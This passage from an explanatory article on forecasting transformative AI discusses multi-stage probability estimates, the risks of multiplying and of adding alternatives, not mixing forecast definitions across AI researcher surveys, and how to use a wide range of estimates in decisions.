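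The method gives 41% for 2100, so its answers are not always tiny. That calculation leaves out the fast-learning step, because even AI invented in 2070 would have 30 years to train. Chip production is almost certain in this calculation, by analogy with car production. Someone in 1880 would have been wrong to think that factories could never make enough cars. The first five steps combine to 57%, almost the same as the low column before halts. The five derailments amount to an *s* of 0.28, compared with 0.15 in the low column, which is why the result is 41% rather than the low column's 48%.

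The comparison also suggests that the 2043 estimate is too low. If TAI has a 0.4% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 41% chance by 2100, its average yearly chance after 2043 must be more than 40 times as high as before. Some increase makes sense because technologies need time to mature, but probably not one this large.

Any formula for the probability of an event with several requirements has to multiply something, so Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way, quoted on Arbital, goes too far. It is safer to use few steps, make sure they concern different things, and include the alternatives. The formula used here multiplies only three quantities and adds other routes before multiplying.

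*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, which comes from adding alternatives carelessly. Someone who lists ten routes to TAI, gives each a 10% chance, and treats them as independent will get a total of 65%. If all ten depend on the same missing discovery, the true figure could be little more than 10%. This is why *h* is a single rate for all other routes together and applies only to worlds where present methods have failed.

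### Mixing definitions

Forecasts of different events can look like a disagreement or a change of mind. One source's capability forecast is 37% by 2035, while the tournament superforecasters' growth forecast is about 3% by 2100. If both forecasts were for the same event, the probability that it had happened would fall over time, which is impossible.

A less obvious mistake is to compare answers to different questions across the surveys of AI researchers. In all three rounds, the forecast date for every job was over 60 years later than the date for every task, as Convergence Analysis notes. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for jobs moved 48 years earlier, according to Sarma and colleagues, and the date for tasks also moved earlier. But comparing the 2022 date for tasks with the 2023 date for jobs would wrongly suggest that researchers' forecasts had moved 56 years later.

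Before combining two forecasts, a forecaster should write down what each one counts as success, whether the AI has to be on sale or widely used, and whether the forecast assumes that nothing interrupts research. The last condition matters for *s* because, if survey respondents were told to ignore wars and bans, the forecaster still has to lower the probability to account for them.

### Treating a wide range as ignorance

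The range from 48% to 96% is wide, but it excludes some views, such as the view that TAI this century is a remote possibility, unless someone can name and defend an input outside the table. It also shows what people who disagree should argue about.

Adamczewski recommends summarising a survey with two points on its distribution, such as the 20% and 80% dates, instead of a single median, so that readers don't take the median as a prediction of when the event will happen.

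People who need a single probability can take a weighted average of the columns. Giving half the weight to the central column and a quarter to each of the others yields 76% by 2100 and 39% by 2035. The 2100 average is below the central figure because the low estimate is further from that figure than the high estimate is. For 2035, the high estimate is further away, so the average is above the central figure.

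Whether a wide range matters depends on the decision. For Open Philanthropy's question about the next 10 to 20 years, narrowing the range would change little, since even the low column gives 10% within nine years. But a company that would build a power plant only if it thought TAI by 2035 was more likely than not would need to know which column is closest to the truth.

Sarma and colleagues compare the problem to defence planning, where planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would have serious consequences. Sarma and colleagues also advise deciding in advance what evidence should prompt a new assessment, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Either event would greatly raise the 2035 figure for *F*. Evidence that would change the 2100 figure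 as much is harder to specify, because it would have to concern a lasting ban, the limits of present methods or the success of new ones.
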